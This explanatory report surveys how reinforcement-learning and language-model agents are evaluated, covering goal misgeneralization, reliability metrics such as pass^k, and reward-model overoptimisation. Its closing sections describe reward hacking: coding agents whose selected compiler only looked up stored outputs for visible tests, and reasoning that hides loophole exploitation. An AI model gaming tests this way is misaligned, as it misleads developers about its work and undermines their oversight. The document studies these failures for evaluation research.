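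How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level could find them anywhere. But when Langosco's team trained an agent to find cheese placed within a region around one corner of a maze, it kept using location as a guide unless the region was quite large.

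The 55% in the calculation is close to a result from a follow-up paper, *CoinRun* (2023), in which an ordinary trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and *CoinRun* suggests that the small difference may simply come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. An agent heading right can easily collect a coin on its way by accident. As with the random agent in the Overcooked kitchens, the pass rate is hard to interpret without a baseline.

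The same paper proposes as a remedy an agent that keeps learning, without reward, in levels where the coin has been moved. In a situation where the ordinary agent stayed stuck at the end of the level, this agent went back for the coin.

### Models that differ only in their random seed

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues saw the same behaviour with several random seeds. The training levels allowed more than one target, and the agents consistently learned to pursue the same wrong one. In other cases, the target an agent learns depends on chance.

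*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) examines models that make predictions from images, text or medical records. It calls a training procedure underspecified if the procedure can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Nothing in the procedure favors one of these models over the others, so something arbitrary, such as the random seed, determines which one the developer gets.

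To detect this, the researchers trained models that differed only in such arbitrary choices, confirmed that their accuracy matched on held-out data, and then ran stress tests. Some tests compared accuracy across groups, such as patients with different characteristics. Others used data from a different source, or altered one input at a time to see whether the output changed when it shouldn't. The models' results diverged on the stress tests in every application the researchers studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

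Scores fell overall, but the important result was how much they varied between models. For example, five hypothetical models might all score 95% on held-out data. If they all fall to about 60% on a stress test, the training data probably cause the same fault in every model. If their scores range from 50% to 90%, the same data can produce both good and bad models, and the developer can keep the best. A developer who tested only one model and got 60% couldn't tell which case applied.

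D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with a conflict between held-out accuracy and good behaviour. Their example of such a conflict is a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn marks around lesions they thought were cancerous. The marks may reflect knowledge that isn't visible in the lesion. Relying on the ink, like relying on misleading backgrounds in image recognition, raises accuracy on held-out images but lowers it in a clinic where nobody has drawn the marks yet.

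When training is underspecified, at least one of the equally accurate models may already behave well, so robustness need not reduce accuracy. It therefore makes sense to train several agents and use a robustness test to choose among those with equal validation reward. This can fail in CoinRun, where every seed can learn the same shortcut, so agreement between seeds doesn't rule out underspecification, although differences between them are evidence of it.

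### High reward without cooperation

A team's reward also may not show who did the work. In Overcooked, a person may compensate for an agent that contributes little, and the team still gets 20 points for each soup.

*Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of whether two players depend on each other. It describes each action by what must be true beforehand and what becomes true afterwards. If one cook puts an onion on a counter and the other picks it up, the first action makes the second possible. The pair of actions counts as constructive if the onion ends up in a delivered soup and the cooks haven't just passed it back and forth.

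The experiments used two of the original kitchens, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. Neither player can make a soup alone in Forced Coordination, but either can in Counter Circuit, where passing onions across the long middle counter is quicker than carrying them around it. The table gives Counter Circuit results for agents from four training methods, including Fictitious Co-Play. The scripted partner passes onions over the counter for the agent to put in the pot.

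| Training method | Reward with its own copy | Constructive handovers with its own copy | Reward with the scripted partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 120 | 10.2 | 36 |
| HSP | 120 | 1.8 | 0 |
| MEP | 100 | 1.1 | 43 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 60 | 0 | 0 |

COLE and HSP earned the same reward when each was paired with a copy of itself, but COLE's cooks made more than five times as many useful handovers. Their rewards differed only with the scripted partner, when HSP delivered nothing. Handovers didn't reliably predict performance with that partner either, since MEP made very few with its own copy and still did best with the scripted partner.

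Even COLE mostly ignored that partner's help. Its 36 points correspond to about 1.8 soups, which need more than five onions. There were only 0.6 constructive handovers on average, so COLE must have fetched most of the onions itself.

Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 students, 31 of whom were in the final sample, to play with the agents. The correlation between reward and constructive handovers was 0.81 in Forced Coordination and 0.19 in Counter Circuit. The Forced Coordination figure is high partly because nobody can deliver a soup in that kitchen without handovers. The Counter Circuit figure supports the researchers' claim that reward is a poor measure of cooperation when cooperation is optional.

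In Counter Circuit, the agents left 70% to 98% of the players' potential handovers unused, compared with 37% to 41% in Forced Coordination. The measure counts any object placed where the other cook could use it, so some potential handovers may not have been attempts to cooperate, since a person might put an onion down to free their hands.

Low interdependence also isn't necessarily a fault. Two cooks who each make soup efficiently on their own may be a good team, and if the developer cares only about soup, the reward is the right measure. Working alone becomes a problem when a partner expects help or relies on a shared plan. In preliminary experiments, the researchers added 0.3 times the number of constructive handovers to the training reward for three of the methods. Handovers increased, while the ordinary task reward stayed about the same. The agents could apparently learn to cooperate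 more without delivering fewer soups, though this evidence comes from training, not from games with people.

### When an altered task is a new task

One objection to all the altered games is that an agent trained on one task shouldn't be expected to do well on another. This is correct for someone who will only run the agent in standard *Pong*. The opponent's paddle always follows the ball there, so using the paddle's position to decide where to move works well, and DQN's score of 19 is a better guide to its results than its −15 in an altered game.

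The objection also holds if the original task never determined the right answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem in 89% of the cases where the red line was not in the way. The agent therefore relies more on colour than on shape, but nothing in its training made shape the correct choice.

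An alteration can also remove the source of the reward. In *Kangaroo*, the player is a mother kangaroo trying to reach her joey, and punching monkeys also earns points. PPO scored 13,525 in the original game and zero in a version without the monkeys and other dangers, while people's scores rose from 460 to 2,431. Blüml and colleagues observe that agents prioritize killing enemies over reaching the joey. But an agent that collects points from monkeys is doing what the score rewards, so the failure comes partly from how the game is scored, which is a different problem from the agent learning a shortcut.

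The objection is much weaker when the reward and the right action stay the same. The moved coin is still worth 10 points, and the ball in *Pong* still has to be hit. An agent could still fail the altered version through lack of skill if that version were harder. The human comparison largely rules this out for games such as *Freeway*, because people who had practised only the original did much better in the altered one.

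The comparison with human players doesn't prove that training on the original game should have taught the agent to do the same. People already know what a ball or a road is. The participants could also keep learning during their 15 minutes with the altered game, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. They were also beginners, so they had few specialised habits that an alteration could disrupt. They lost the original *Pong* by 15 points on average, whereas a professional games tester in an earlier study won by about 15. A comparison with expert players, or with agents that get a short period of extra training, would be fairer.

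For deployment, whether such changes will occur matters more than whether the agent could have known better. If they will, the developer can add them to training or arrange for the agent to ask for help. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let CoinRun agents call on a supervisor in unfamiliar situations, which consistently improved their results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, agents asked only after making a mistake. That state didn't seem to represent the coin at all, so it couldn't indicate that the coin had moved.

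## Language-model agents: success rates, repeated runs and altered conditions

The Atari and CoinRun agents failed when something in the game changed, but an agent built on a language model can also fail a task it solved an hour earlier with the same instructions and tools. The model usually picks words partly at random, so two runs of one task can diverge early and end differently. Even with this randomness switched off, results vary a little because busy servers don't always do arithmetic in the same order.

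For language-model agents, the counterpart of validation reward is the share of benchmark tasks they solve. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt as a success or a failure. Many developers run each task once and report the average success rate.

### Two agents that both solve 80% of tasks

Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks. A steady agent always solves the same eight and always fails the other two. An erratic agent solves each task with probability 0.8 on every attempt. Both average 80%, but a customer can rely on the steady agent for those eight tasks, while the erratic agent may fail any of the ten on any attempt.

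Repeated runs can tell them apart. The metric pass^k is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. It comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. If the agent succeeds in one attempt with probability p, then

pass^k = pᵏ

for that task, and the benchmark score is the average over tasks. With k = 8, the steady agent scores (8 × 1 + 2 × 0)/10 = 0.80 and the erratic agent scores 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The order of the calculation matters, because raising the average success rate to the eighth power would give 0.17 for both.

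A similar-looking metric, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits a developer who can check the results and keep a good one, such as code that passes a set of tests. It is the wrong metric for an agent that issues refunds, because every attempt has consequences.

Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency. The variance of a pass-or-fail result is p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives

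1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that it passes half the time scores 0.

| Metric | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| pass@8 | 0.80 | Almost 1 |
| pass^8 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

The February preprint of the study divided the variance by p(1 − p) instead of by its maximum. The variance is nearly equal to p(1 − p), so every task with mixed results would have received about the same score. The later version includes a note thanking readers for spotting a mistake in the calculation.

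### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from n recorded runs, of which c succeeded. The standard estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run was a success:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, compare this with the simpler estimate (c/n)ᵏ. The first is correct on average, while the second tends to be too high. The table applies both to one task that the erratic agent attempts ten times. The true value is 0.168.

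| Successes in ten runs | How often this happens | Standard estimate | Simple estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 26.8% | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 30.2% | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| 7 or fewer | 32.2% | 0 | 0.06 or less |
| Average over many sets of ten | | 0.168 | 0.287 |

A single failure in ten runs lowers the standard estimate of pass^8 from 1 to 0.2, and the estimate is zero about a third of the time. Its standard deviation is 0.30 for a single task. Averaging over ten tasks of this kind reduces the standard deviation to about 0.095, which is still more than half of the value being estimated. Ten runs per task are therefore too few to estimate pass^8 precisely on a small benchmark.

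The bias of the simple estimate also appears in published results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) introduced Thinkingbox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, and ran each task 20 times. The simple formula gives OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a pass^20 of 11.75%, but the model succeeded in all 20 runs on only 44 tasks, or 8.7%. The standard formula gives this same 8.7%, because k equals n.

More runs can't make up for a shortage of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of an average score over m tasks with n runs each, treating the tasks as a random sample of those the agent might meet:

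variance = (b + w/n) / m

Here b is the variance of the true success probabilities between tasks, and w is the average of p(1 − p), the variation between runs of one task. Extra runs of the same tasks reduce only the second part. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, which would make many chance differences between agents look real.

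### Fifteen models under repeated and altered conditions

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. They used 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, in which the agent changes bookings or issues refunds for a simulated customer. A program then compares the final state of the database with the correct one.

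Each model went through the tasks under ordinary conditions and under three kinds of alteration.

| Test | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Repetition | Ran each task five times without changing it |
| Paraphrase | Had GPT-4o write five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments |
| Tool faults | Gave each tool call a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error |
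| Altered interface | Renamed data fields, changed date and time formats and rearranged the tools' responses |

For the three alterations, the score is the robustness ratio of altered to ordinary accuracy, capped at 1.

The researchers switched off deliberate randomness in the models where they could. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't offer that setting, so they ran on their defaults. Differences in consistency between these models and the others may therefore partly reflect the different settings.

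Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but the overall reliability score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for every model, so agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They tended to take the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

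Most models scored close to 1 with faulty tools and altered interfaces, but their scores varied widely when the wording was paraphrased, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing has less effect on τ-bench because only a few tool calls are valid at any point. A GAIA agent that interprets a question slightly differently may start a different web search and build on the mistake.

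After each task, the researchers also asked the agents how confident they were. In recent models, average confidence was closer to the actual success rate. On GAIA, though, recent models were not noticeably better than earlier ones at identifying which tasks they had got wrong, and some were worse. Developers need an agent to do this if they want it to pass difficult cases to a person.

### When failing counts as reliable

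An agent that fails every task every time has an outcome consistency of 1. This makes sense for a measure of repeatability, but it complicates comparisons between weak and strong models. If an agent's average success rate is a, its average consistency can't be lower than (2a − 1)², the value it would have if the agent were equally likely to succeed at every task.

| Average success rate | Lowest possible consistency |
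|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

A model that improves from 20% to 50% can therefore become less consistent because it now solves some tasks some of the time. Rabanser and colleagues attribute smaller models' good consistency to their having fewer solution paths to choose from than larger models. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because they repeatedly fail the same tasks. On GAIA, some models were more consistent on harder questions, and the researchers think low accuracy was the likely reason. An evaluator can separate the two explanations by comparing models with similar accuracy, or by adding pass^k, which gives no credit for repeated failure.

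*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-stage analytical tasks. In one category, 11 of 13 agents had a pass^3 of zero, and the best had 0.111. The failures recurred when agents retried the same tasks, so these agents had a fault that more attempts would not fix.

The robustness ratio can also favour a weak agent, and pass^k does not always correct for this. For example, an agent that always solves the same half of the tasks, whatever the wording, has a higher robustness ratio than one that solves every task with probability 0.9, falling to 0.81 under paraphrase.

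| Metric | Weak but stable agent | Stronger agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy under paraphrase | 50% | 81% |
| Robustness ratio | 1 | 0.9 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |
| pass^5 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| pass^8 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The stronger agent has the higher pass^k for up to six attempts and the lower pass^k from seven onward. The weaker agent could still be the better choice if its owner knows which half of the tasks it can solve and gives the rest to people. Its consistency is of little use if nobody can tell in advance which tasks those are.

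Capping the ratio at 1 also slightly lowers its average for agents that the alteration doesn't affect. Suppose an agent solves each task with probability 0.8 and attempts 26 tasks once under each condition. If it happens to do better under the alteration, the ratio still counts as only 1, so good luck can't offset the times it happens to do worse. The ratio would average about 0.95 even though the alteration made no difference.

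Agents can also be consistent in one respect and not in another. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) measured how much coding agents varied between runs in the number of steps they took, the commands they used and the code they submitted. Across 200 combinations of model and task, variation in the number of steps had a correlation of only 0.14 with variation in commands, and no positive correlation with variation in the submitted code. An agent that always takes about 30 steps may therefore submit different code each time.

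### How severe the alterations were

The near-perfect scores for tool faults say less about the agents than the 20% fault rate suggests. According to the procedure in the study's appendix, the program that injects the faults also retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The call fails for good only if all three retries fail:

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

An agent therefore sees a fault in about 2% of its calls. If a task takes ten calls, about four runs in five contain no visible fault. Nine in ten of these faults are explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The rest are incomplete, garbled or empty responses, which an agent could easily mistake for real answers. The test shows that agents cope with occasional, obvious faults, but not how they would cope with a tool that was down for an hour or returned wrong data without an error.

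The interface changes on τ-bench were also fairly mild. A field called "flight_number" became "flightNumber", and 14:00 became 2:00 PM. When the agent used a renamed field in a request, the test program translated it back, so the database worked as before. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test larger changes, such as a new version of a tool or a reorganised database.

The paraphrase test has a different weakness, because rewording a task can change its difficulty. One GAIA-style example in the appendix asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A paraphrase mentions both France and Paris, which saves the agent two steps. A paraphrase could also lose a detail the agent needs. GPT-4o was instructed to keep all the information, but the clean-up step described in the appendix removed only formatting debris and very short texts, so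 it would not have caught a missing detail. All the models faced the same paraphrases, so the differences between them are more trustworthy than the size of any one model's drop.

The paraphrases also mixed new wording with typos and missing words, so the score alone doesn't show which of these caused a drop in accuracy. The study defines milder paraphrase levels that change only the wording, and comparing results across levels would help separate the causes.

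Researchers can vary the user's personality as well as the wording. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) simulated customers who ranged from patient to confrontational. On one customer-support task, the agent succeeded every time with some personalities and half the time with others. But the experiment had only 19 conversations across five tasks and four personalities, so ordinary variation between runs could explain the difference. Simulated customers may also behave differently from real ones.

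### What changed when faulty tasks were removed

The original airline section of τ-bench had 50 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 of them because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors, including wrong answers in the marking key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues then compared results on the full set and the corrected set of 26.

Accuracy was much higher on the corrected set for all the agents, and confidence estimates improved for nearly all of them. If the marking key is wrong, an agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident, so part of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark.

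Consistency and robustness did not reliably improve, which follows from how the metrics treat repeated failure. For example, the erratic agent might succeed 80% of the time on each of the 26 sound tasks, while errors in the other 24 make success impossible.

| Metric | All 50 tasks | 26 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 42% | 80% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.67 | 0.36 |

On the full set, the faulty tasks add 24 perfectly consistent failures. Removing these tasks almost doubles the agent's accuracy and almost halves its consistency, though the agent hasn't changed. The robustness ratio stays the same because impossible tasks lower accuracy by the same factor under both conditions. Not all the real errors made a task impossible, so the actual effects were probably smaller and more mixed.

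The corrected set is more valid but has only 26 tasks. Each task makes up nearly 4% of the set, so a single difficult one can noticeably change an agent's accuracy. More runs would measure performance on those tasks more precisely, but would not measure how the agent handles airline requests unlike them.

### Results from other benchmarks in 2026

Several other studies found a wide gap between how often agents succeed at least once and how often they succeed every time. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), coding agents' pass@3 scores were two to three times their pass^3 scores. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave agents 17 engineering simulation tasks and ran each five times. Claude Opus 5 with a simple set of tools had a pass@3 of 96.5% and a pass^3 of 77.1%. No combination of model and tools in the study had a pass^3 above 78.8%.

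These gaps exaggerate how much performance drops when an agent must succeed on every run, because pass@k rises with the number of runs k while pass^k falls. An agent that solves each task with probability 0.8 on each independent run has a pass@3 of 0.99, nearly twice its pass^3 of 0.51. Comparing pass^k with the average success rate gives a better measure of the drop.

The term "capability–reliability gap" can also refer to the difference between an agent's best run and its usual performance. In *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026), a GPT-5 agent attempted five machine-learning research projects three times each. It beat the existing methods in only one of the 15 runs, but in that run it also beat the solution that human researchers had published. Judging the agent by its best run would overstate its performance, whereas an ordinary average would have shown that it usually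 failed.

Thinkingbox provides some evidence that the gap is closing for certain models.

| Model | Average success | pass@20 | pass^20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46.3% | 84.8% | 11.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | not given here | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | not given here | 93.9% | 17.6% |

GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 12 points higher than that of GPT-5.2, an earlier OpenAI model, and its pass^20 was 35 points higher. Astra ranked fifth by average success but second by pass^20, behind Claude Opus 5. In this comparison, reliability improved faster than accuracy, contrary to the trend that Rabanser and colleagues found. However, the comparison covers only one benchmark and one pair of models, and the pass^20 figures come from the simple estimate, which tends to be too high. The improvement also isn't general, since Kimi-K3 solved almost every task at least once but fewer than a fifth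 of them dependably.

Developers can also improve repeatability without making an agent able to solve new tasks. In *FIRE*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) looked at what agents were doing just before they failed, then added instructions or blocked certain actions at those points. On 87 command-line tasks with two attempts each, the share that GPT-5.6 Sol solved both times (pass^2) rose by eight tasks, from 64.4% to 73.6%. The share it solved at least once changed by only one task. With two attempts, the average success rate is halfway between these two shares, so it rose by only 4 or 5 percentage points.

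Agarwal and Jain work for a company that sells reliability tools, and they based the added rules on observed failures, so performance on other tasks is a stricter test of the rules. In a further comparison on 14 tasks, a cheaper model with a fixed set of rules scored 71.4% and Sol without rules scored 64.3%, a difference of one task.

Milletarì and Kundu found a similar pattern when they compared Qwen-3.8-27b on Thinkingbox with and without further reinforcement learning. Average success was 4 to 14.5 points higher with the extra training in each of five business areas. The share of tasks solved at least once in 20 attempts was almost the same, so the training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already solve.

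Despite its higher average, the trained model did worse on 126 of the 507 tasks. It did better on 291 and the same on 90. Only 164 of these changes were large enough to distinguish from run-to-run variation, and roughly 25 would appear that large by chance even if nothing had changed. Like the average, a pass^k score for the whole benchmark can hide losses on individual tasks, so *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) compares repeated runs task by task, using statistical tests that can detect both improvements and losses.

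### Whether more capable agents make these metrics redundant

Measuring reliability separately can distinguish agents with equal accuracy, such as the steady and erratic agents. One objection is that a sufficiently capable agent will be reliable anyway, since an agent that solves every task is also perfectly consistent. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for perfect accuracy, but argue that agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep making harder benchmarks.

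The objection also has some force for agents that are less than perfect. Rabanser and colleagues designed their metrics so that higher accuracy would not automatically raise them, but outcome consistency only partly meets that aim. It can take any value from 0 to 1 when accuracy is 50%, but must lie between 0.96 and 1 when accuracy is 99%, so it hardly differs between agents that are this accurate.

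The remaining questions at that point are how often the agent fails and how much harm each failure does. In *New Paper*, their blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan consider whether people could tolerate a 1% error rate, even with unpredictable errors. They think that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being a concern. An agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would fail ten times a day at 99% accuracy, once a day at 99.9%, and once every 100 days at 99.999%. If a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect, a much higher failure rate may be acceptable. In a brainstorming tool, giving the same answer every time would be a fault.

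The post also concedes that reliability isn't necessarily improving slowly just because it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in its data continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. Rabanser and colleagues doubt that it will, because they expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on Thinkingbox is 58%, well below 90%.

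## When the score rises and the behaviour gets worse

A program has to compute the reward, so the reward usually stands in for an outcome that is harder to measure. A company that wants clean floors might reward a robot for every time step in which its camera sees no dirt. That score is a proxy reward. The true reward would measure whether the floor is free of dirt. A robot that covers the dirt with a rug earns a high proxy reward and a low true one.

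Only a different measure will reveal this. Hiding the dirt scores well in every room, so more validation episodes or more varied rooms won't help. The CoinRun agents, which learned a shortcut under a correct reward, lost reward once the coin moved, but an agent that exploits a faulty proxy can keep its high score wherever the developer tests it.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) compares two hand-written cleaning policies in 20 random layouts. One policy hides whatever dirt it is standing on, and the other carries dirt to a bin. Their average proxy rewards were 24.0 and 23.9, but their true rewards were 0.0 and 3.6. A developer who kept the policy with the higher proxy reward would keep the one that never cleans. The comparison shows that the proxy reward can't distinguish the two policies, but since neither was trained,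 it doesn't show how often training would produce the one that hides dirt.

### Why the highest score is usually too high

Developers often save copies of an agent at intervals during training, called checkpoints, and keep the one with the best validation score. Each checkpoint's score has two parts:

score = true quality + error

Picking the highest score favours checkpoints that are good, but it also favours checkpoints whose errors happen to flatter them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case, in which quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If a checkpoint scores x points above the average, its true quality is above the average by an expected

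x · Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

For example, if quality varies between checkpoints with a standard deviation of 3 points and error has a standard deviation of 4, only 9/25 of any lead is real. The best-scoring of 20 checkpoints will score about 9.3 points above the average but be only about 3.4 points better than average. The best-scoring of 1,000 will score about 16.2 points above the average and be about 5.8 points better. The larger search finds a better checkpoint, but it also increases the overestimate from about 6 points to more than 10.

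Running the agent on fresh episodes will correct for any error due to luck in the validation episodes, but not for an error in the proxy itself, because the same faulty rule scores the fresh episodes.

In this simple case, true quality still rises with the score. Quality can fall only if the error grows as the agent changes its behaviour. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. Longer answers may be better in a scoring program's training data, so the program learns to give them higher scores. A language model trained on this score may then write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps.

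### The curve that turns down

To train a language model on human preferences, developers ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scores the language model's answers. Reward-model overoptimisation means training the language model to increase this score for so long that its answers get worse by the standard people care about.

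Measuring this with real people would have required a huge number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They treated the smaller model's score as the proxy reward and the gold model's score as the true reward.

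The researchers optimised the proxy with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to track how far the answers had moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n sampling it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10.0 for the best of 60,000.

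As the distance grew, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose, levelled off and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A higher α means a faster initial gain, and a higher β means an earlier and steeper decline. Under the best-of-n formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who uses the same reward model to score validation prompts won't see the peak, because validation reward is then also a proxy reward.

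The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it predicted results well up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more preference data both reduced the decline in gold reward. Training a larger language model made little difference to where gold reward peaked. A penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

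The gold model is also only a stand-in for human judgement. People sometimes prefer an answer that merely looks right, and the experiment leaves out this further gap between what people choose and what they want.

Later work extended the result. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. In their simplified model, the most that true reward can improve is

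σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of human comparisons, σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, and p is the share of those answers relevant to a given prompt. Once K is larger than the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit and adds to the risk of overoptimisation. Collecting more data raises the limit slowly. With p = 1, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only 38%. Aouad and colleagues found the predicted dependence on data in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller proxies.

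### Coding agents and the tests they can see

For a coding agent, the proxy is often the share of tests that its program passes. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth et al., 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. Each task had a written specification, a set of tests the agent could run while it worked, and a second set that was hidden from it. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the hidden tests checked the same features in combination. A database program might pass separate tests for joining tables and grouping rows but fail when one query required both.

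Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their pass rates on the hidden tests varied widely. With the coding agent Claude Code, the average gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler, early version | 53% | 43% |
| Compiler, version the search selected | 97% | 0% |
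| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% |

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. An automatic search produced an early version that did this, but the version it selected for its higher visible score only looked up stored outputs for the visible tests, so it was useless for any other program. The selected version scored 44 points higher than the early one on the visible tests and 43 points lower on the hidden tests.

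Longer searches did not reliably narrow the gap. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap often grew as the search went on. The gap was also wider on bigger projects. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. But size explained only about a fifth of the variation, so some small tasks had wide gaps too.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference between the pass rates a "reward hacking gap", but a wide gap doesn't prove that an agent exploited the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this point about its own hidden tests, and counts a solution as reward hacking only if a monitor confirms it, for example because the code copies values from the visible tests. Deliberate exploits were rare in SpecBench. Far more often, an agent had written features that worked separately but failed when combined. Weaker models had wider gaps, as one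 would also expect if they couldn't build such large programs.

Either way, the visible score overstates how well the program works, but the cause matters when a developer tries to close the gap. Zhao and colleagues added tests of combined features to the visible set, and the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9. It grew by 25 points on the compiler task and hardly changed on several others. An agent can learn from better tests what it has missed and still lack the ability to build it.

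### Other checks during training

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by using two evaluators. A lenient one supplies the reward, and a strict one marks the same programs without influencing training. The tasks and programs are identical, so any difference between the two pass rates must come from the scoring, whereas in SpecBench part of the difference could come from the hidden tests being harder.

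Agents that call tools such as search engines or databases can also improve on a proxy while getting worse by a stricter standard. *SLCA-GRPO* (2026) tracked ToolPO, an existing training method, and found a run in which proxy metrics improved while strict success fell from 0.65 to 0.51. Strict success required a score of at least 0.9 for how the agent carried out the task. In the 3-billion-parameter model, that score levelled off at about 0.84, so the agent could improve on average and still miss the threshold. These were single runs scored by a language model, and the paper cautions that ToolPO doesn't always fail this way.

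The same paper reports results for an 8-billion-parameter model trained by another method, which rewarded complete plans. The reward for completeness roughly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.43, but the error count rose from 0.39 to 0.59. The reward apparently did little to penalise invalid tool calls, so the agent could get a higher reward while making more of them.

A reward can also measure one outcome accurately but omit another. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model rewarded only for correct final answers increased its tool use from 2.2 to 6.8 turns. The extra calls are a fault only if they cost money, take time or carry some risk. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) trained agents that must ask for information before answering. Their reward improved, but their ability to choose informative actions levelled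 off or declined. This is a problem if the developer wants an agent that investigates properly, and not just better answers.

Reading an agent's written reasoning may not reveal that it is exploiting a loophole, because its explanation can still be plausible. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) studied this in reasoning tasks, including ones with only a few possible answers. Accuracy rose sharply on the training tasks, where the loophole worked, but stagnated or fluctuated on the test.

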